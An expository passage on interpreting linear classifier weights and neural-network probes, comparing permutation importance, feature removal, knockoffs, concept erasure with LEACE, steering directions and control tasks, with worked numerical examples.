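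### Shuffling a feature

The check that takes the least computation is permutation importance, the loss in performance when a researcher shuffles one feature's values among the cases. It needs no retraining and works with any kind of model. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trace the method to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests.

For a linear model, we can work out the result in advance. Replacing x with a shuffled value x′ changes the score by w(x′ − x). The errors of a least-squares model on its training cases are uncorrelated with every feature, so the expected squared error rises by the average square of this change:

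w² × average of (x′ − x)² = 2w²Var(x)

The factor of 2 appears because x and x′ each contribute one variance. For standardised features, the rise is 2w², so shuffling ranks the features in the same order as their absolute weights.

Shuffling therefore cannot expose a suppressor. In the heartbeat example, the weights are (1, −1) and the features' variances are 10 and 9. Shuffling the first electrode raises the squared error by 20, and shuffling the second, which records only the heartbeat, raises it by 18. Wilming and colleagues show that the same problem arises for the best possible classifier of two Gaussian classes, where the suppressor's score is above zero whenever its noise correlates with the other feature's. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero instead of shuffling its values only halves the score.

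Shuffling is still a fair test of weights read as a description of the model, and it puts features with different units on one scale. The version in *LUCID* (2026) compares predictions before and after shuffling instead of comparing them with the true label, so it tests only the model. But if a researcher reports that shuffling "confirmed" a weight map, the test has shown only that the classifier uses the weights it has.

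*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that shuffling a useless feature can raise the error on new cases, however many there are, if the feature correlates with a useful one. Suppose two standardised features correlate at 0.9 and their true weights are (0.5, 0), but a small training sample gave (0.7, −0.2). The errors in the two weights nearly cancel as long as the features rise and fall together. Shuffling the second feature breaks that link and raises the squared error by about 0.07.

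### Inputs that never occur

Shuffling also creates cases that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. Two Gaussian features correlated at 0.9 differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations in fewer than one case in 1,000, but in 29% of cases after one is shuffled.

This can make the scores far too large. For the pair of features from the section on correlated features, with weights of 0.74 and −0.26, the squared error is 0.74. Shuffling the first feature raises it to 1.82, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the features and predicting the average for everybody. This happens because the classifier still gives the shuffled feature a weight of 0.74.

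A further difficulty with flexible models is that nobody knows what they will do far from their training data. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depended linearly on ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked this pair above three features with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. With linear models, it ranked the features in the order of their true coefficients. This result supports shuffling as a measure of what the model does with each feature, but gives no reason to think that shuffling can find the signal.

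### Removing a feature and retraining

Training a new model without the feature avoids impossible cases. Statisticians call the loss of performance LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". For a standardised feature, this amounts to moving its weight to zero and letting the other weights readjust. By the earlier formula for such a change, the explained variance falls by

w² / (variance inflation factor)

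For the two features correlated at 0.9, the inflation factor is 5.3 and the results are as follows.

| Check | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Fall in explained variance after removal | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last row shows that the second feature explains 16% of the variance in the target by itself. Removing it barely matters because the first feature can replace it, so someone who saw only the third row might wrongly conclude that the second feature is almost unrelated to the target.

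For least squares, removing a feature is equivalent to the usual significance test of its weight. The loss divided by the noise variance per case is the square of the number of standard errors between the weight and zero. With 100 cases, the second feature's loss is 0.013 and the noise variance per case is 0.0074, so its weight is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, as before. A researcher who has already run the significance test learns nothing new from removal.

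Suppressors pass this test too. Removing the second electrode in the heartbeat example lowers the explained variance from 100% to 10%, and removing the first lowers it to zero.

Removal can also make irrelevant features appear significant. *AICO* (2025), which proposes a different way to test features, found that this happened much more often with removal than with the other methods it tested. Removal compares two separately trained models, and small accidental differences between them may not cancel out. Repeating the comparison over several splits of the data, and choosing the penalty again each time, reduces the risk of mistaking these differences for an effect of the feature.

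### Conditional shuffling and knockoffs

A researcher can keep the original model and still avoid unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as a pregnant man, by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. Suppose a case has x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 1.2. With a correlation of 0.9, the predicted value of x₂ is 0.9, which leaves a remainder of 0.3. Conditional shuffling replaces this remainder with one from another case, perhaps −0.4. The new x₂ is then 0.5, whereas plain shuffling could have made it −2.

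Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model, the expected rise in squared error is twice the loss on removal, which is 0.21 and 0.03 for our pair. The method also correctly gives the useless feature, whose estimated weight is −0.2, an average score of zero on new cases. It requires an extra model for every feature, to predict it from the others. Swapping the remainders is strictly valid only if they are independent of the other features. If they are larger for older patients, for example, swapping them would create unrealistic cases again.

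In the *knockoff* method, the researcher generates an artificial copy of each feature, called its knockoff, without looking at the class labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave all the correlations among the features unchanged. The researcher trains one classifier on the originals and knockoffs and compares each feature's absolute weight with its knockoff's. If a feature adds no information about the class beyond what the other features provide, it and its knockoff are equally likely to have the larger absolute weight.

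The number of knockoffs that beat their originals gives an estimate of the false discoveries. Suppose 40 features beat their knockoffs by more than some threshold, while three knockoffs beat their originals by as much. The standard estimate adds one to the three as a precaution, so about four of the 40 features, or 10%, may be false discoveries.

When two features are near-duplicates, it is hard to distinguish either one from its knockoff. If both features in our pair get equally good knockoffs, each knockoff must correlate with its original at 0.8 or more, so the classifier gains little by using the original instead. Recent variants such as *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) offer finite-sample guarantees for any type of model, but they still test whether a feature adds information that the others don't provide, so a suppressor can pass.

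### Removing whole groups

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that if two features are perfectly correlated, removing either one does not make predictions worse, even if both are highly predictive. When voxels outnumber people, removing any single voxel likewise does not worsen the fit to the training data, so testing voxels by removing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

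Removing related features together solves this. In the earlier example of one voxel and a group of 100 identical voxels, both signals correlated at 0.5 with the target. Removing one voxel from the group doesn't change the explained variance, but removing all 100 lowers it by 0.25. Removing the single voxel lowers it by the same amount, although ridge gave that voxel fifty times the weight of each voxel in the group.

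For our correlated pair, the losses from removing each feature separately add up to 0.12, but removing both together gives a loss of 0.26. The difference is information that either feature can supply. Hooker and Mentch consider removing features jointly and then retraining the most reliable way they know to detect this overlap, and they point out that it can't be determined from any set of single-feature scores.

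If we shuffle the two features together, keeping each pair of values intact, the squared error rises by 0.53. That is half the increase from shuffling the first feature alone, because the pairs remain realistic. Shuffling the two columns separately would bring back the impossible combinations.

The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the results, for instance from a brain atlas or the correlations among the features. A large loss then supports a claim about the group, not about each voxel in it.

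### What recent guidance recommends

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) sort the methods by what a nonzero score implies. A nonzero score from conditional shuffling or removal indicates that a feature is informative given all the others. One from a model trained on a single feature indicates that the feature is informative by itself. Plain shuffling can indicate this too, but only if the feature is independent of the others within each class. The heartbeat example does not meet this condition, and real recordings hardly ever do.

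One test used 10,000 simulated cases with five features. X₂ was almost a copy of X₁, and neither was related to the target. X₄ was a noisier copy of X₃, and the target depended on X₄ and X₅. A linear model with products of features reached an R² of 0.997, but it included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, which was harmless because the two parts cancelled. Plain shuffling broke this cancellation and made both features look relevant. Single-feature models correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as relevant.

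Removal and conditional shuffling picked out only X₅. Ewald and colleagues count this as fully correct, but X₄ adds a little information, since the target depends on it and X₃ is an imperfect copy of it. By their formulas, removing X₄ should reduce performance about 1% as much as removing X₅, which is easy to overlook on a chart scaled to the largest bar. A feature that directly affects the outcome may therefore have a score that looks like zero.

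*Beyond the Black Box* (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning's summary of this guide, stresses that no single score can reveal more than one type of association. A doctor might find that one method ranks cholesterol first and another ranks blood pressure first, and both could be right. The summary adds that plain shuffling has become less popular. It is even less useful for a linear classifier, because its result can be calculated from the weights and standard deviations.

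The guide does not settle whether removal or conditional shuffling is better in practice. Removal requires a good model of the class without the feature, while conditional shuffling requires a good model of the feature itself, and which is easier to build depends on the data. The guide strongly recommends computing all such scores on cases the model did not see in training, because even random noise can look important on training data.

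Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, agree that removal and conditional shuffling measure the same thing under squared error, apart from the factor of 2. They consider this measure suitable for choosing which features to buy or keep, but not for showing which ones carry a shared signal. For linear models with Gaussian features, their alternative reduces to Genizi's formula, which divides all the explained variance among the features. It gives our correlated pair 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to the full 0.26 apart from rounding error. That seems a fairer account of two features that both rise with the target. But the formula also gives the second electrode in the heartbeat example 45% of the explained variance, so it does not reveal suppressors either.

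### Testing the feature on its own

Comparing a feature's average in the two classes, or training a classifier on that feature alone, is the simplest check, and it does expose a suppressor. In the heartbeat example, the second electrode has the same average in both classes, whatever weight the classifier gives it. Ewald and colleagues also suggest direct statistical tests for this purpose, since elaborate importance scores are unnecessary when only two variables are involved.

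A large weight without any association suggests a suppressor or an interaction. Take the earlier pair of coin flips, which determine the class only together. If we code each as 0 or 1, call the class 1 when they differ and add their product as a feature, a linear classifier can be exactly right:

class = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The weight of x₁ is 1, but x₁ alone carries no information about the class. It is still half of what determines the answer, so it does more than cancel noise. A researcher can't distinguish this case from a suppressor using the numbers alone, and has to know how the features arose.

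Combining this test with removal narrows down the reasons for a large weight.

| Association alone | Loss on removal | Likely explanation of the large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign as the weight | Large | The feature carries information that the others lack |
| Same sign as the weight | Small | Other features duplicate it, so read the group |
| Opposite sign | Large or small | The weight mostly corrects for other features |
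| None | Large | Suppressor or interaction |
| None | Small | Probably chance |

A claim that a feature has no association with the class needs evidence. With 100 cases, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so a feature whose true correlation with the class is 0.1 will usually fail a significance test. A confidence interval shows how large an association is still consistent with the data. A comparison of means will also miss a feature that differs between the classes only in its spread. A linear classifier cannot use such a difference directly, but the difference may still matter to a scientist.

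### Does the map look sensible?

Most readers trust a map if it looks plausible, for example if it highlights the visual cortex in a visual task. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and others in which practitioners chose among explanation methods mostly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition.

Reading a linear image classifier's weights as an explanation is tempting because they can look like the classes it was trained on. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of lecture notes from a Stanford computer vision course, describes each class's weights as a template that the classifier compares with an image. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, produces a horse template that seems to have two heads. Some horses in the set face left and others right, and the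 classifier has only one template for both.

The template faithfully shows how the model scores images. Suppose that one pixel is bright when a horse's head is on the left, another is bright when it is on the right, and both have a weight of 1. Every real horse scores 1, and a horse with two heads would score 2. The two heads in the map are therefore not a training error, though the map doesn't show what a typical horse looks like.

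Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction moved the score towards the wrong class. That direction depends only on the sign of the pixel's weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

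The arithmetic is simple. For a digit in the positive class, the new score is

w·(x − 0.25 sign(w)) = w·x − 0.25(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

so every pixel pushes the score the same way. The images have 784 pixels. If every weight had a size of 0.05, the score would fall by 9.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.35.

The weights predicted exactly which change would defeat the classifier, which is strong evidence for the model reading and equally strong evidence against reading them as a description of what makes a 3 a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the picture of the signs was "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. A reader who judged the map by its plausibility, as is usual, would have rejected it even though it was completely accurate about the model.

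Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, looked at the same classifier's weights and disagreed. They thought the map resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, as one would expect. Part of the disagreement comes from how the weights were displayed. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that keeping only the signs makes border pixels with weights near zero as prominent as the strokes of the digits. Still, if experts can disagree about whether a map of two digits makes sense, their agreement about a map of the brain is weak evidence that it can be trusted.

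Galloway and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with a strong ridge penalty, starting its weights at the average 3 minus the average 7. Both digits are visible in the trained weights. This classifier misclassified 4% of ordinary digits, compared with 1.6% for the classifier with the less readable map. On digits altered by the sign method, the error rates were 59% and 99% respectively. Readability was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary images, though someone who wants robustness may reasonably prefer the classifier with the more readable map.

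Tanay and Griffin's geometry explains how a weight map's appearance can change greatly while the classifier's accuracy barely changes. A weight map can be a mixture of two pictures, A and B, where the data vary a million times less along B than along A. In their example, tilting the classifier from 9 to 81 degrees towards B changes the mixture from 0.99A + 0.16B to 0.16A + 0.99B. The map now looks almost entirely like B, but only 0.2% of the cases change class. If B is speckle, a good classifier will have an ugly map. If B happens to resemble a familiar brain network, the map will be beautiful, but the resemblance will be meaningless.

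Brain maps also make it easy to find a plausible explanation by chance. Ye and colleagues highlighted nine of 116 regions. If a neuroscientist could explain how any of 30 regions might be involved in flying, a random list of nine would include at least one of them 94% of the time. A stricter version of the check is to mix the real map with 19 maps from shuffled labels and see whether an expert who has not seen it can pick it out. An expert who guessed would be right one time in 20. Even if the expert succeeds, they may have recognised a suppressor, as with any test based on shuffled labels.

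An implausible map is still useful as a warning. Large weights outside the head or on the border of a photograph are a good reason to look for artefacts, as long as the researcher checks plausible maps just as carefully.

### A procedure for testing a map

Any procedure should begin with accuracy on new cases, but there is no universal threshold. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, lowered the accuracy of random forests by removing either features or cases. On simulated data with independent features, removing the best features left the ranking of the rest intact, while removing cases disrupted it. Results on six medical datasets were mixed: the ranking held up significantly better under feature removal in one dataset and under case removal in another. Low accuracy is therefore more worrying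 when it comes from a small sample. For activation patterns, though, a weak classifier is a problem at any sample size.

1. Write down the claim before looking at the map. Say whether it concerns the classifier, the information in a feature alone, the information it adds to others, or a cause.
2. Measure accuracy on new people or recordings. If it is no better than chance, stop.
3. Retrain on separate halves of the data and with several reasonable penalties. Drop any detail that does not recur.
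4. Test each highlighted feature alone, with a confidence interval. If it shows no association or one of the opposite sign, do not present it as the location of a signal.
5. Remove the feature and retrain, then do the same with its whole group of correlated features. Measure the losses on new cases. This step matters most for claims that a feature is necessary or adds something.
6. If the claim is about location, compare the map with the difference between the class means, and plant a signal of similar strength to see how often the method finds it.
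7. If the claim is about a cause, find or run an experiment that changes the feature itself. If that is impossible, state the causal assumptions and have someone who knows the field try to break them.
8. Only then consider whether the map looks sensible, and treat a surprise as a reason to repeat the earlier steps.

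## Can the weights of probes inside neural networks be read this way?

The features of a linear classifier can also come from inside a neural network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one per artificial neuron, which later layers use to compute their own. A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the network. To find out whether a language model represents the sentiment of a text, for example, a researcher gives it a few thousand positive and negative reviews, records one layer's activations at the last word of each, and trains logistic regression to predict the label from them.

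Probe weights have all the problems described earlier for voxel weights, because activations also have correlated noise and different scales. In some layers, probe weights are also hard to interpret because the neurons are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But researchers can change the activations and observe what the network does, which is much harder with a brain.

### A direction, a ranking or a map

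If a layer has 4,096 neurons, its activations are a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe's weights are a vector in that space. Researchers often treat this vector as representing the concept the probe detects. They compare the vectors of different concepts, or add a concept's vector to the activations to make that concept stronger.

The weights can also be used to rank neurons. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) probed AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, for more than 1,000 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. Each filter in a convolutional network is a small detector applied at every position of the image. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activations over the image, trained a probe on the averages, kept the filters with the largest absolute weights and trained again on those alone. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy levelled off at about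 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept.

A single filter was rarely enough, but 50 filters usually did as well as the whole layer. The filter with the largest weight may not respond to the concept. It could be a suppressor, or it could need a large weight only because its activations are small.

To map image positions, Fong and Vedaldi trained a probe that works at each position separately. They set each filter's activation to 1 if it was in that filter's top 0.5% and to 0 otherwise, summed the weighted values, and marked the positions where the predicted probability exceeded one half. Because the same weights apply at every position, the map shows scores rather than weights, and it differs for each picture. It can be checked against hand-drawn outlines of the objects. But each position in a late layer depends on a large patch of the picture, so the map is coarser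 than it looks.

### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activations x by a matrix M. We can rotate the activations with a matrix R and build the opposite rotation into the next layer:

(MRᵀ)(Rx) = Mx

The rotation R leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes the probe's weights from w to Rw. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A researcher probing the original network would report a dedicated sentiment neuron, while one probing the rotated network would report a code spread over two neurons, even though both networks compute the same function.

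This freedom exists in the residual stream, the main pathway of a language model. The stream is a running sum that each layer reads through matrices and adds its output to. A ranking of its individual coordinates means little unless separate evidence shows that training made some of them special.

The choice of axes matters right after a rectifier (ReLU), which sets every negative activation to zero, one neuron at a time. A rectifier turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), the rectifier changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Fong and Vedaldi used activations from after the rectifier, so their filters are real parts of the network. But a recognisable theme doesn't prove that a filter is special, because in earlier work they cite, random combinations of filters also picked out image patches that looked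 meaningful.

Rotating a layer's activations preserves the angles between directions, but stretching them can change those angles, and the next layer can undo either change just as easily. By the rule for changing features, a transformation T turns the weights into T⁻ᵀw and the pattern into Ta. Suppose that both start as (1, 1) and we multiply the first neuron by 10. The weights become (0.1, 1) and the pattern becomes (10, 1), so two vectors that pointed in the same direction are now 79 degrees apart. The angle between two probes therefore depends partly on how the network happens to scale its neurons.

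### Removing a concept

The probe's weights are the best direction for detecting a concept, while the activation pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. For two classes, this pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. The distinction matters because removing one direction from the activations has a different effect from removing the other.

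Two neurons might behave like the heartbeat electrodes, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The signal s is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while d is +3 for long reviews and −3 for short ones and is unrelated to sentiment. The probe's weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). We remove a direction by subtracting each case's component along it.

| Removal | x₁ | x₂ | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new probe |
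|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s + d | d | 0 | 100% |
| Weight direction | d + s/2 | d + s/2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Pattern direction | 0 | d | 10 | 50% |
| LEACE | d | d | 1 | 50% |

Removing the weight direction makes the old probe score every review zero, but the neurons still carry information about sentiment. Both neurons now equal 3.5 or −2.5 for positive reviews and 2.5 or −3.5 for negative ones, so a new probe with a threshold of 3 classifies three of the four cases correctly. Removing the pattern direction instead leaves no information about sentiment for any probe to find, but it also erases what the first neuron recorded about length.

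The last row is a method from *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. One half of the proof uses the fact that common training losses, including those of logistic regression and least squares, are convex. This means a classifier's average loss is never lower than if every case received the average score of its class. If the class means are equal, these average scores are equal too, so a constant does just as well.

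An eraser therefore has to cancel the difference between the means, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, which is the pattern. It is free to choose how it measures the amount to subtract, and LEACE makes the choice that changes the activations least. For two classes, its formula reduces to

new x = x − δ · w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)

where μ is the overall mean. The weights measure how much of the concept a case contains, and the subtraction runs along the pattern. In the example, w·(x − μ) is s, w·δ is 2 and δ is (2, 0), so LEACE subtracts exactly (s, 0) and leaves d in both neurons. Belrose and colleagues describe the same operation as whitening the activations, removing one direction and undoing the whitening. The descriptions match because the weights and the pattern point the same way in whitened coordinates.

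Experiments by Belrose and colleagues show both errors from the table. They used an older method, iterative nullspace projection, to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. This method trains a probe, removes its weight directions and repeats. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase the 18 tags.

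They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. The prediction error of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte when they used LEACE, and to 3.24 when they used a method that removes the pattern without adjusting for correlations. It stayed at 0.69 when they erased random directions instead. The unadjusted method evidently destroyed other useful information, as it did with review length in the table, so it would have made parts of speech look far more important to the model than they are.

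The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and their usual training losses. A nonlinear layer may still detect a concept from the spread of the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. If one class has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, both average zero, but a random case from the second class has a two-in-three chance of outranking one from the first.

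### Patterns in deep networks

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) introduced PatternNet, the first extension of patterns to deep networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a small linear model with its own weights and pattern. To explain an output, the usual gradient method works back through the layers and multiplies by the weights at each step. PatternNet multiplies by the patterns instead, and a companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies by the product of weight and pattern.

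Rectifiers complicate this because they set a neuron's negative outputs to zero, so its weights have to cancel distractors only for inputs that make its output positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore computed one pattern for those inputs and another for the rest.

They tested the patterns on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Patterns did much better, but the test favored them because their definition makes the remainder uncorrelated with the output.

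In a second, more independent test, the researchers covered patches of an image in order of supposed importance and recorded how fast the network lost confidence in its answer. The paired patterns did best by a large margin, while a single pattern per neuron did no better than the weights. In deep networks, then, the benefit of using patterns depends on treating the rectifier correctly.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the idea to concept activation vectors, which are probe weights that represent a concept in an image classifier. They replaced the weights with the difference between the class means. To find the true direction, they added concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activations changed. The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the probe weights were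 in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for all three datasets. However, the weights of a support vector machine were better for separating images with the concept from images without it.

The mean difference was almost certain to do better in the first comparison, because the true direction was defined as an average difference between images with and without the concept. The effect on later analyses is more informative. A popular test measures whether moving the activations along a concept vector would raise the network's score for a class. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂ and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1). The concept then has no effect on the score, since 1 − 1 = 0. But if a strong distractor varies along (0, 1), the probe's weights will be close to (1, 0), and the test will give an effect of about 1.

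Pahde and colleagues also ran the test on artificial pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wings, defines each class, so a network has to use that part. The test gave the strongest possible result for all three networks with mean differences, but for only one with probe weights, which understated how much the other two depended on that part.

Like any pattern, a mean difference also includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose positive reviews tend to be longer, so d averages +1 for them and −1 for negative ones. The class means then differ by (4, 2), and the pattern points partly towards length. The weights are still (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ still equals s. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends the mean difference for finding the direction of change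 when other factors are under control. The best way to control them is to use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept.

### Steering a language model

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a language model's activations while it generates text. If the mean difference is the direction in which activations change with the concept, it should steer better than the probe's weights, even where the weights detect the concept better.

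*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts with 144 training texts each. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
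|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two directions detected the concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered the model more than twice as well. Neither steered it nearly as well as simply asking the model in a prompt. The tie in detection probably reflects the texts more than the directions, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

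Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested harder concepts and compared directions more carefully. They studied the truthfulness of answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment of reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed directions with the ridge version of the discriminant formula, (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows. A strong push in any direction disturbs a model, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

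The best detector had a λ close to the average variance of an activation and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with a λ 10 to 316 times the average variance, which is much nearer to the mean difference. When steering for truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. The ordering was the same in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

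The sentiment results match the theory less closely. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect. But the texts used to compute the directions differed from the prompts used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. It is therefore well supported that the best detector and the best steering direction differ, but the exact best direction depends on the setting. All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

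The same study transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. It used different formulas for weights and mean differences, as the transformation rule requires. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. A probe that works in two models is therefore weak evidence that both can be steered in the same way.

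### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself from its training data, with the network supplying little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always have label 12 and "run" always label 3. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. (Shuffling labels case by case, as in a permutation test, would not detect this, because memorised words would be no help on new sentences.)

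The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate and could memorise almost everything, which is a good reason to use linear probes. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

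The check has drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task without learning any parameters, so the task is an odd measure of a probe's complexity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and low selectivity is not always due to the probe.

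*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. They are a useful baseline, but they test only whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful and not whether its direction is. The probe with weights (1, −1) could be perfectly selective and still have half of its weight on a neuron that carries no information about sentiment.

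### Changing the activations

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses a concept by moving its activations along the concept's direction and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The result depends on which direction they choose. In the two-neuron example, suppose the next layer computes one of three sums.

| The next layer computes | Result | Change after adding the pattern (1, 0) | Change after adding the weights (1, −1) |
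|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | s | +1 | +2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | s + 2d | +1 | 0 |
| x₂ | d | 0 | −1 |

Adding the pattern gives the right answer every time, because it does exactly what a change in s would do. Adding the weights can miss a real effect or show a false one. In the second row, the network's output depends on sentiment, but adding the weights has no effect. In the third row, the output doesn't depend on sentiment, but adding the weights still changes it by altering the value the network uses for length.

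Any strong steering can change behaviour, so the test also needs random directions for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. With stronger steering, random directions also changed these inconsistent answers much more than confident ones. Without the random directions, the researchers might have attributed this pattern to the concept, when almost any disturbance produces it.

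A failed intervention shows only that this change, at this layer and strength and on these inputs, did not alter the measured behaviour. The network may still contain the concept and even use it. The direction may be wrong, as in the second row of the table, the push may have been too weak, or other layers or later words may contain copies of the information. Fel and colleagues also cite evidence that some concepts lie along curves or in several dimensions, where a probe can detect them but a push in a straight line may not change them properly.

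If pushing activations along the probe's direction fails to change a behaviour, the failure is more informative when the same push changes another behaviour. It is also more informative when pushes along the mean difference, at several strengths and at several layers all fail, but changing the input works. The researcher can then reasonably conclude that the network's use of the concept, if any, does not depend on that direction.

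The layer where a probe is most accurate is also not necessarily the layer where an intervention has the most effect. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer at a time, the model's word predictions hardly suffered before layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. The small effect in early layers does not prove that BERT ignores parts of speech there, since later layers may be able to work them out again from the surrounding words.
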